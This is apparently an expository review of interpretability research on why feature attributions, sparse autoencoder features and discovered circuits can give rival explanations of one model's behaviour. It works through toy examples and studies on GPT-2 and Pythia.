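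Someone who sees an output of 1 at (1, 1) might say that x_2 explains it. This is correct if the model is f, because x_1 and x_2 were each sufficient to cause the output (a case of overdetermination), but false if the model is g, because changing x_2 never changes g's output. The data don't show which model made the prediction, and testing (1, 0) doesn't help because both models output 1 there. The models differ only at (0, 1), where f outputs 1 and g outputs 0.

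Two people can therefore credit the same prediction to different features for several reasons. The model may use several features that are each sufficient for the prediction, as f does. It may use only one of several features that are correlated in the data, as g does. Or the two people may have scored the features with methods that measure different things.

### Scoring the features of f and g

A leave-one-out score is the change in output when one feature is removed, here by setting it to 0. At (1, 1), removing either x_1 or x_2 alone leaves f's output at 1, so both scores are 0, even though removing both features would change the output.

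The Shapley value avoids this result. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. One adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each feature makes when it arrives:

φ_i = average over all n! orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

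S is the set of features added before feature i, and v(S) is the output when only those features are present. With a zero baseline, absent features are set to 0. Whichever of x_1 and x_2 is added first raises f's output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of one half.

A third approach is to find the smallest sets of features that are each enough to produce the output. For f, these are {x_1} and {x_2}.

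| Method | f: x_1, x_2 | g: x_1, x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley, zero baseline | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |
| Shapley, interventional | ¼, ¼ | ½, 0 |
| Shapley, conditional | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ |
| Sufficient subsets | {x_1} and {x_2} | {x_1} |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the interventional and conditional versions in its survey of scoring methods. Both versions fill in absent features with values from the data instead of setting them to 0. The interventional version draws these values at random, regardless of the present features, while the conditional version draws them only from cases that match the present features. The table assumes that half the files mention both words, so the average output is ½ and only the remaining ½ is divided.

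The conditional version gives f and g the same scores, and it credits x_2 in g even though g does not use x_2. Unlike the other methods in the table, it never runs the model on (0, 1), because that input does not occur in the data. Its scores correctly describe what we can infer about the output from x_2, whether or not the model uses x_2. Learning that x_2 is 1, for example, tells us that g will output 1.

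Even the methods that distinguish f from g cannot detect when one feature is only a backup for the other. A program could compute f by checking x_1 first and stopping if it is 1. At (1, 1) it would never read x_2, but it would get the same scores throughout the table as a program that reads both.

### Attention weights as Shapley values

Each payoff has only one set of Shapley values. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, see this as an advantage over attention weights, which have many alternatives. But someone still has to choose the payoff. The table uses three payoffs, so it has three sets of Shapley values for f and g.

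Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also offer a proof that if some token receives more attention than another, attention weights cannot be Shapley values for any payoff. Shapley values add up to the total payoff, so the proof takes the payoff to be the total attention. In a transformer, the weights that a token gives out sum to 1 however many other tokens are present. A token that gives out attention therefore adds exactly 1 to the total whenever it joins a group, so its Shapley value is 1. But tokens receive unequal amounts of attention, so those amounts can't all be 1. A token that gives out no attention adds nothing when it joins, because the others only redistribute their weights. Its Shapley value is 0 even if it receives attention.

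This proof assumes that the model recomputes its weights whenever a token is missing, and the claim is false without that assumption. If the weights in the earlier review stay fixed at 0.6 for "superb", 0.3 for "pleasant" and 0.1 for "slow", and the payoff of a group of words is the sum of their weights, then each word always adds its own weight, so its Shapley value equals that weight. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also use fixed values in their positive result about attention flow, a score that treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes between layers. They compute the flow once, for the whole text, and don't recompute it when words are removed.

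Any list of numbers can be made into Shapley values in this way, so we learn little about attention from doing so. A payoff based on the prediction is more useful. If the weights stay fixed and the payoff is the weighted sum that the readout receives, the three words have Shapley values of 1.8, 0.3 and −0.1. The negative value means that "slow" counts against the positive prediction. Attention weights can't represent this because they are never negative.

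Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make a similar claim about leave-one-out scores, but model g is a counterexample, since both methods give its features scores of 1 and 0. They are right that the two methods can differ when features are redundant, as happens with f.

### Sufficient subsets in trained models

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to find sufficient subsets of a text's words, meaning subsets that keep the model's output above a chosen threshold when all the other words are masked. A text has too many subsets to try them all, so the method starts with the full text and repeatedly masks whichever word lowers the output least, replacing its vector with an average one. Once every word is masked, it restores the words in reverse order until the output is back above the threshold. The restored words form one sufficient subset. The method then masks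 that subset and searches the remaining words for another.

In one case, a recurrent network predicted a high aroma rating from a long beer review. The search found three subsets of the review with no words in common, each enough on its own for the same prediction.

The search can miss relevant words because it never puts a word in more than one subset. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least two of its three inputs are 1. When all three are 1, any two are sufficient for that output. The search finds one pair and stops, since the remaining input is not sufficient alone. That input appears in no subset even though it matters as much as the others.

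Carter and colleagues also compared models that perform about equally well. They trained a recurrent and a convolutional network on the beer reviews, and two kinds of network on handwritten digits. Input subsets sufficient for one model were usually not sufficient for the other. For the digit 4, one network relied on a few neighbouring strokes and the other on pixels spread over the whole digit. These explanations differ because the models do, so both can be correct.

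### Correlated features and retraining

When x_1 always equals x_2, g and its mirror image, a model that copies x_2, fit the training data equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) builds a theorem on this. If retraining can produce either model, no ranking of features can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning without ties. A faithful ranking must put x_1 first for g and x_2 first for its mirror image, so only a tie could make it stable.

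Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend training at least 25 models and averaging their importance scores, which gives features like x_1 and x_2 about the same score.

The average is a sensible summary of what the data can support, but it may be wrong about a particular model. In their example, a lender's model uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated, and retraining can change which one ranks as more important. They call a report that names income as the main reason for refusing a loan a coin flip. But chance only determines which model the lender ends up with, and the applicant needs to know about that model rather than an average of 25 others.

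### Why scoring methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them said they had often seen scoring methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six popular methods on four datasets: records of criminal defendants, loan applications, news articles and photographs.

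For a neural network trained on seven features of the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For news articles, most pairs of methods put the same word in fewer than 10% of the top 11 places. This measure is strict, since moving the last word to the top shifts every other word by one place and reduces the agreement to zero. But the methods also often disagreed about which words belonged in the top 11.

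On photographs, two methods that scored whole patches of an image had a rank correlation of 0.90 with each other, while two that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Explanation methods can disagree about which input feature matters most without any of them being wrong. Suppose a model outputs 2x_1 + x_2, with x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 10. The gradient is 2 for x_1 and 1 for x_2, which ranks x_1 first. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 2 and 10, which ranks x_2 first. Both rankings are correct, because a small change in x_1 affects the output more than an equal change in x_2, while x_2 contributes more of the total. In other cases the methods may be wrong, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that they may increasingly produce "differently false explanations" as models become more complex.

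This explains much of the pattern of agreement between methods on the defendants' records. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. Gradients multiplied by the input agreed closely with integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input and multiply by the difference between the two. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

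Sarpong and Commey conclude that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting methods is correct, because the methods rest on different assumptions. This is a good reason to state the assumptions, for which Sarpong and Commey provide a checklist. But a definite question, such as whether changing x_2 can ever change the output, has an answer, and some methods get it wrong. Data scientists seem to have little guidance on resolving disagreements between methods. In a further survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of the responses showed people either using arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do.

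*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. In the two-model example, training for agreement between leave-one-out and Shapley scores would favour g over f. The resulting explanation is simpler, but it explains a different model and leaves f unexplained.

### An impossibility theorem for feature attribution

A single method can also fail at the task people use it for. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family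 of Shapley scores, have both properties.

The theorem concerns what can be inferred from such a score about the model's behavior near the input. In an invented example with one feature, the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Model A's output rises steadily from 3 at the baseline to 5 at the input. Model B's output also starts at 3, but it climbs to 6 when the feature is 0.75 and then falls to 5 at the input. Completeness requires the feature's score to be 5 − 3 = 2 for both models, even though a small increase in the feature from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

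Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score for a feature, a moderately flexible class of models contains a model with both. That model only needs to bend in the right way between the input and the baseline. Nobody using only the score can therefore be sure of doing better than guessing at whether the model's output rises or falls with the feature, or whether it responds at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that drew such a conclusion, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

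Two of the papers above misreport this result. Caraker and colleagues write that it shows completeness and linearity are incompatible, and Sarpong and Commey write that it shows no method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties. But SHAP is both complete and linear. The theorem instead limits what people can infer from SHAP's scores.

A guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including strange ones that training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, ten trained on each of eight datasets. For 20 examples per dataset, they used attribution methods to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They checked the predictions by changing the feature and rerunning the network. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case.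 Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but they were no better than chance on images.

As a remedy, they suggest querying the model directly, as with (0, 1) above. This can take many runs. They calculate that a test of whether any of ten features matters, using about 20,000 runs, would catch more than 90% of the sensitive models without a false alarm, under certain assumptions about how fast the output can change.

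### Features learned by sparse autoencoders

So far the features have been given in advance, as words, pixels or columns of a table. To explain what happens inside a language model, researchers first have to decide what its features are. A single entry of a hidden state is a poor choice because it often responds to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that looks for better ones. Its encoder turns a vector h from inside the model into a much longer list of numbers z_1, …, z_F, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector from them:

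h ≈ z_1 e_1 + z_2 e_2 + … + z_F e_F

Each e_i is a fixed direction learned in training. The formula leaves out a constant term. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping the list sparse, either through a penalty or, in the TopK version, by keeping only the k largest numbers. Researchers call each direction a feature and give it a name, such as "percent symbols", based on the texts in which its number is above zero.

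Different explanations can fit the same vectors. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two true features always occur together, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. This is the problem of x_1 and x_2 inside the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a stronger result for vectors that all lie along one line. A TopK autoencoder can rebuild them from two features that lean away from the line on opposite sides, so that the sideways parts cancel. The features can lean in any direction and by almost any angle, so infinitely many autoencoders can rebuild the vectors perfectly, and two of them may have almost nothing in common.

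Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the learned features vary between training runs. They trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting values. The researchers paired features across the two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

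Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was a good predictor of when it would be active. Its nearest available match in the other autoencoder responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such features are a useful way to divide up the model's vectors, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

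Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that much better agreement is possible. They chose training settings for consistency and reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features, also on Pythia 160M. The results don't conflict, because the earlier figure was the share of features with similarity above 0.7, not an average, and the autoencoders in *Position* were half the size and read from a different place in the model. Average similarity was 0.96 for the most common group of features and 0.51 for the rarest.

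Song and colleagues also show why disagreement between runs need not mean that the features are wrong. They generated data from 80 known features and trained autoencoders with room for 160. The learned features had a similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but only 0.77 to those from other runs. Because the autoencoders had room for more features than the data contained, each run learned different but acceptable versions of the same features.

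In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each feature reappeared across 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. Removing unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's next-word predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

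The unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of the space from run to run. Different sets of directions can describe the same region equally well, just as positions on a map can be given by north and east or by north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 almost every time but divided up the plane differently in each run. In such cases it may be a mistake to ask which direction is the real feature, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

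A good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found particular features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was nearly as good as the reference's, but only 2% of features strictly matched between the two, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens.

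A convincing description is also weak evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. An automatic labelling system could still produce descriptions of the features that scored well, but hardly any of the features reappeared when the researchers changed the random seed.

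## Studies that find several circuits for one behaviour

Even when an explanation names a circuit, a different circuit may produce the same behaviour, or people may disagree about what the circuit's parts compute. In a very small network, researchers can look for these rival explanations by checking every possibility. Méloux and colleagues did this with networks they had trained on logic functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

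### Every explanation of a tiny network

There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both:

(x_1 OR x_2) AND NOT (x_1 AND x_2)

Another is to check for each of the two acceptable cases:

(x_1 AND NOT x_2) OR (x_2 AND NOT x_1)

A full explanation says which steps the network carries out and which neurons carry out each step.

Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it. To test this strategy, Méloux and colleagues took a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, removed parts of it in every possible combination, and ran what was left as a separate network. If it still computed XOR without error, they counted it as a perfect circuit. They then looked for ways to label each of its neurons as a logic gate. The labels had to be consistent, meaning that each gate, given the values read off its input neurons,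 always produced the value read off its own neuron.

Other researchers propose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. They change an intermediate step of the algorithm, make the matching change in the neurons that supposedly carry out that step, and compare the outputs. The algorithm gets a perfect score if its output agrees with the network's after every change.

Neither strategy led to a single answer. With one, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in the network, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. With the other, they tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways to map them onto the neurons with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm.

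Suppose a neuron's value is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we read every value above 0.3 as a 1, and an AND gate if we put the cut-off at 0.7. If neurons in the next layer can also be read in more than one way, as they may be, the number of combined interpretations grows quickly.

Some of these explanations don't really conflict. One could also describe the invented neuron as counting how many inputs are 1, which makes "OR" and "AND" two partial descriptions of the same thing. Two of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that doesn't affect the output. The result that two separate algorithms passed the test of changing intermediate steps is harder to dismiss, because that test was meant to detect what the network computes on the way to its answer.

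Méloux and colleagues then varied the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping of an algorithm. The medians of 38 and 910,000 are too low because the researchers skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

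Training a network to compute more logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations. In networks with three neurons per hidden layer, that number fell significantly as the functions increased from one to four, with no clear change beyond four. A language model uses its parts for a huge range of tasks, which may reduce the number of competing explanations, but it also has vastly more parts, which may increase it.

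They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was too big to search completely, so they searched only its last few layers, which had three neurons or fewer each, and found 3,209 circuits there. They add that the whole network has at least this many only if its earlier layers also contain a valid circuit. All of the earlier layers together would count as one, so the condition matters only if the circuit there must be small.

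### Two circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 Small. The model's main task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and a circuit passes if it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Guessing between the two names would be right half the time.

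Nobody can try every subset of GPT-2's roughly 32,000 connections, so Chen and colleagues trained a switch for each one while leaving the model's own weights alone. Each connection e has a learned number l_e, and σ(l_e), which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the search favours keeping it. A connection whose switch ends up off passes on zero. The search penalises wrong answers, large circuits, and circuits that the rest of the model can do without. Once it had found a circuit R, they ran it again with an extra penalty for reusing R's connections:

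overlap penalty = (sum of σ(l_e) over the connections in R) / (number of connections in the model)

This gave them two circuits, A with 1,158 connections and B with 1,289, that both chose the right name every time. The circuits share 96 of their 2,351 distinct connections, or 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. They found similar pairs for eight other tasks, with accuracies from 91% to 100% and overlaps from 5% to 11%. The circuits in each pair overlap much more in their attention heads and feed-forward blocks than in their connections.

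Chen and colleagues collected 20 circuits for the name task. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20, which they take as evidence against a common core. But when everything except those 11 connections was set to zero, the model still chose the right name more than 90% of the time. The circuits may therefore share most of what matters for the task, even though they differ in hundreds of less important connections.

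The number of competing circuits also depends on how much of the model's output a circuit has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues used a different search method and found that when circuits had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair shared 34% of their connections. When the circuits only had to produce the right name, the least similar pair shared 6%.

### Whether the intact model runs both circuits

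Chen and colleagues distinguish their result from the known cases in which a backup component takes over after damage, writing that their circuits are "already present and active during standard model operation". However, the 100% scores come from running each circuit with everything else set to zero, which never happens in normal use. The search had about 32,000 switches to set and rewarded any setting that picked the right name, so it may have built a new way to do the task out of GPT-2's parts. One could check this by running the same search on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

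Their own removal test is closer to normal use. They switched off circuit A and kept all the other connections, including 1,193 of the 1,289 in B. If B were a second working route, the model should still have chosen the right name. Instead, its accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing. Removing B had the same effect.

Both circuits may need the 96 connections they share, so that removing either circuit disables both. Or B may work only when the rest of the network is silent. The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits make the first explanation more likely. Either way, A and B are not independent routes that could each produce the behaviour in the intact model.

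The gap between isolated and normal operation is even clearer in the smallest circuit. Chen and colleagues searched within the 11 connections and found three that choose the right name 86.7% of the time. They form a chain from the input to the first feed-forward block, then to the values of one attention head in a late layer, and then to the output.

In the three-connection circuit, the head receives no input from which to compute its queries and keys, so its keys are the same at every position and softmax gives every position the same weight. In the intact GPT-2, the head receives this input and can attend to particular words, so the circuit uses the head in a way that GPT-2 does not.

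It may even use the head for the opposite purpose. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the name task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), found that this head mostly attends to the right name and lowers its score. With equal weights, "John" counts twice and "Mary" once, because "John" appears twice in the sentence. A head that lowers the scores of the names it attends to would lower "John" more, favouring "Mary". This would explain how three connections can do the task without explaining how GPT-2 does it.

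Chen and colleagues also removed the three connections from the otherwise intact model. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, so the model chose the wrong name more often than the right one. If GPT-2 used these connections only as a chain, removing one would lower accuracy as much as removing two, so they must also matter in some other way.

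They argue that even this core is dispensable. When they ruled out all three connections, the search found no circuit that did the whole task well, but it did find good circuits once they separated sentences like "Mary and John … John gave" from sentences like "John and Mary … John gave". Each half is an easier task, though, because the right answer is always the first name in the first kind of sentence and the second name in the second kind. A circuit could therefore succeed without detecting which name appears twice.

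### A theorem about rival circuits

Chen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why rival circuits should be common. It relies on the pigeonhole principle. If there are more circuits than distinguishable outputs, at least two circuits must give nearly the same output. The proof assumes that each connection adds its own contribution to the model's scores for the possible answers, at least approximately, and that the model's answer outscores every other by at least some margin γ. A circuit whose scores all differ from the model's by less than γ/2 then gives the same answer as the model.

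This argument shows that two circuits match each other, but not that either matches the model. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a score 4 points higher than "John". Two circuits that both put "John" 3 points ahead match each other, but both are wrong. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that every circuit it covers gives scores close to the model's. Its main statement also assumes that there are two circuits with little overlap and nearly equal contributions. So it describes what follows if a model has this kind of redundancy, but doesn't show that GPT-2 has it.

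There may also be too few possible circuits for the pigeonhole argument to work. The proof divides a model into its attention heads and feed-forward blocks. GPT-2 Small has 156 of these, which gives about 10^47 possible subsets. If we can distinguish ten levels of score on each prompt, 50 prompts allow 10^50 different sets of scores, so no two subsets have to share the same scores. The argument is more plausible for circuits made of individual connections, since 32,000 connections have far more subsets.

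### Different circuits in Pythia that do the same work

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found many circuits for one behaviour, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied how five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a token from an earlier repetition of a sequence. They built the sequences from words of four frequencies, from rarer to very common, plus a control mixture. They made three sets of sequences for each of these five conditions and extracted one circuit per model from each set, for a total of 75.

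The ACDC method goes through a model's connections one at a time, replacing each one's value with the value it takes when the model reads an altered text without the repetition. If this hardly changes the output, the method leaves the connection out of the circuit.

The circuits looked specialised by word frequency, because in four of the five models, circuits for rarer words were larger, and circuits for the same frequency overlapped slightly more than circuits for different frequencies. But in the largest model, even two circuits for the same frequency shared only 38% of their connections, compared with 37% for different frequencies.

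Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other word frequencies. In the largest model, circuits averaged 88% accuracy on the frequency they came from and 86% on the others. Across the five models, the connections that set one frequency's circuit apart improved accuracy on other frequencies by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. The researchers call this pattern "phantom specialization", because the circuits look specialised but do not behave that way.

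They also looked for a core of connections that the circuits share. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions did as well as the full circuits in every model except the smallest. This looser core is a sort of average circuit, and an individual circuit can work without some of the core's connections. The same pattern appeared in a smaller study of subject-verb agreement.

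The components' functions also point to one mechanism. Researchers already knew that models copy sequences using two kinds of head. One kind records at each position which token came before it, and the other uses these records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In the largest Pythia model, all 25 heads that showed the second kind's typical attention pattern were in the strict core.

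Another of their tests is less convincing than it looks. They replaced the internal state at the last position of one text with the state from another text whose words had a different frequency. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, as it did when both texts had words of the same frequency. But they made the swap at the layer where it worked best, which in three of the five models was the last layer. By then the model may already have found the answer, in which case the swap would transfer that answer however the model had produced it.

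A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The model has to copy a token from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table after another. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of them, removing attention heads damaged only the copying while removing feed-forward blocks damaged only the memorised answers, so the rules clearly used different parts of the model.

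In these six models, circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections and worked equally well on each other's examples. Circuits for different rules shared 21%, and the connections specific to one rule did not help on the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are as separate as these. It might miss a subtler difference, such as one connection that has different functions at different positions in the text.

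### How the search can create different circuits

ACDC can produce different circuits from the same model because each removal affects the next test. Suppose connections X and Y are each enough to produce the output. If ACDC tests X first, removing it doesn't change the output, so ACDC leaves X out. Y is now necessary, so it stays. If ACDC tests Y first, it keeps X instead. Each circuit contains a real cause but doesn't show that the other connection is also enough to produce the output.

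Chen and colleagues got different circuits when they changed the order in which ACDC tested the heads within a layer of GPT-2. The circuits for the name task had an average of 353 connections, but only 174 connections appeared in every run. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so this variation comes from the search, not from a change in the model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons for finding several circuits. The search may be unstable, several small circuits may pass the same test, or the model may have several independent routes. They say that their results directly support the first two but do not settle the third. When they removed any one of the 75 circuits from its model, accuracy fell to 0.44% or less. As with circuits A and B in GPT-2, no remaining route could do the task alone.

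They also found that a common way of scoring circuits makes weak ones look good. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. In the largest Pythia model, the strict core scored 12% with only its own connections, but 85 percentage points more with this generous method. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. A good score may therefore belong to a much larger circuit than the one a researcher describes, which is another reason different circuits can all seem to work.

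### Seven choices that an analyst has to make

Mahale (2026) asked in *Explanation Multiplicity* how much a circuit depends on who looks for it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, and two competent analysts who study the same model should presumably give the same account of it.

Mahale ran the name task on GPT-2 Small while varying seven choices, such as how to rank connections, what to replace removed ones with, and how to measure success. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about its size and whether it lay mostly in early, middle or late layers. These statements differed for 73% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late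 layers.

The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, but much of this low overlap comes from differences in size. In 18% of the pairs, one circuit has 10 connections and the other has 10,000, so they can share at most 0.1% even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. When Mahale compared only the layers that circuits of equal size were in, the disagreement fell to 27% of pairs, against 38% for random circuits. The analysts' choices still matter after this correction, but much less than the 4% overlap suggests.

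Mahale rejects the idea that these circuits all do the same work. Pairs of circuits agreed on whether they got an example right 60.3% of the time, but circuits that made their errors independently would have agreed about 59.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) ≈ 0.015

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable, which seems to contradict Bayat Makou and colleagues.

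One reason for the difference may be that many of the GPT-2 circuits barely do the task. About a third have only 10 connections, and accuracy is as low as 51%, where guessing gives 50%. Two circuits that guess will agree about half the time, which doesn't show that they contain different mechanisms. The Pythia circuits had to do much better. However, kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where the GPT-2 circuits were 95% accurate, so weak circuits are not the whole explanation.

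The two studies also use different standards. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly compare average accuracy, while kappa measures whether two circuits fail on the same examples. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. The circuits in those models had average accuracies of 88% to 96%, so independent errors alone would produce agreement on about 79% to 92%. The Pythia circuits may therefore have a kappa near zero as well.

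Two circuits can have a low kappa and still share a mechanism. Both might contain the connections that usually pick out the right name, while each lacks a different few that help with unusual sentences. They would then fail on different sentences even though they pick out the name in mostly the same way. A low kappa therefore shows that the circuits are not exact substitutes for one another, but it doesn't show how many mechanisms the model has.

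Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the input and kept the method fixed, while Mahale varied the method. Changing the values that the missing connections carry changes the conditions under which a circuit has to work. The Pythia circuits worked when these values came from an altered text, but those in the three largest models failed almost completely when the values were zeros.

### When two descriptions are rivals

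Whether A and B are rival explanations depends partly on the claim being made about them. Each circuit can do the task on its own, so claiming this of one doesn't rule out the other. But GPT-2 can rely exclusively on at most one of them, and the removal tests suggest it relies exclusively on neither.

It is harder to tell when two algorithms are the same. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Whether two algorithms count as the same then depends on how much detail the interpretations include. An interpretation that says only that a program adds the numbers from 1 to 100 fits both the loop and the formula, but one that includes the running totals fits only the loop.

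Sun and Toneva define equivalence between networks relative to a chosen level of detail. They do this because too little detail makes all networks with the same outputs equivalent, while including every weight makes a network equivalent only to an exact copy of itself. On this view, one can't say whether an explanation is unique without first choosing the level.

Their test for equivalence can be run without writing down the algorithm. Given two networks, it makes a variant of the first by changing parts that play no role in the task, then checks whether the variant's hidden states are more similar to those of the original or those of the second network. If both networks use the same algorithm, neither should be consistently closer. After many repetitions in both directions, a score of 1 means the networks are indistinguishable by this test, and a score of 0 means each variant always stays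 closer to its own original.

Sun and Toneva tried this test on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-coded six algorithms and made 100 versions of each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence, and two count to find duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The test therefore seems able to measure how different two algorithms are, not only whether they differ.

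Sun and Toneva also applied the test to the name task, where earlier researchers had found one circuit across several sizes of GPT-2 and another across Pythia models. Average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier findings but isn't independent of them, because Sun and Toneva made the variants by changing only components outside the circuits found earlier. If a model has several candidate circuits, researchers have to choose one before they can run the test.

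Similar hidden states are also only indirect evidence of a shared algorithm. Sun and Toneva prove bounds that connect the two, but the bounds become loose when an interpretation leaves out a lot of detail and many different networks fit it. Such interpretations are often the easiest for people to understand.

### What a stability guarantee adds

If circuits vary from one run to the next, researchers can keep only the parts that keep coming back. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this idea into a guarantee. They run a circuit search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples, deleting each example with probability p. They keep a component if it is in the circuit in more than a share τ of the runs, after allowing for sampling error, and leave out any component that the runs disagree about. With 99.9% confidence, their decision to keep a component would then be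 the same after any r changes to the set of examples, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example and

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The main experiments with images use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. This gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. Covering changes to 59 examples at the same τ would require deleting 99% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large collection.

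The circuits also become smaller. For the name task in GPT-2 Small, Anani and colleagues' circuit needed 13% of the connections for perfect accuracy, while the circuit from the ordinary search needed 30%. For a greater-than task, the figures were 1% and 4%. Many of the connections in an ordinary circuit seem to depend on which examples the researcher used.

This kind of guarantee addresses only one source of rival circuits, because it applies to a single search method. Another method could find a different circuit that is just as stable. If two routes both work, a search that always picks the same one would never return the other. Other researchers have developed guarantees that a given circuit still matches its network when the input changes slightly, but these so far cover only small networks and don't rule out a second circuit either.

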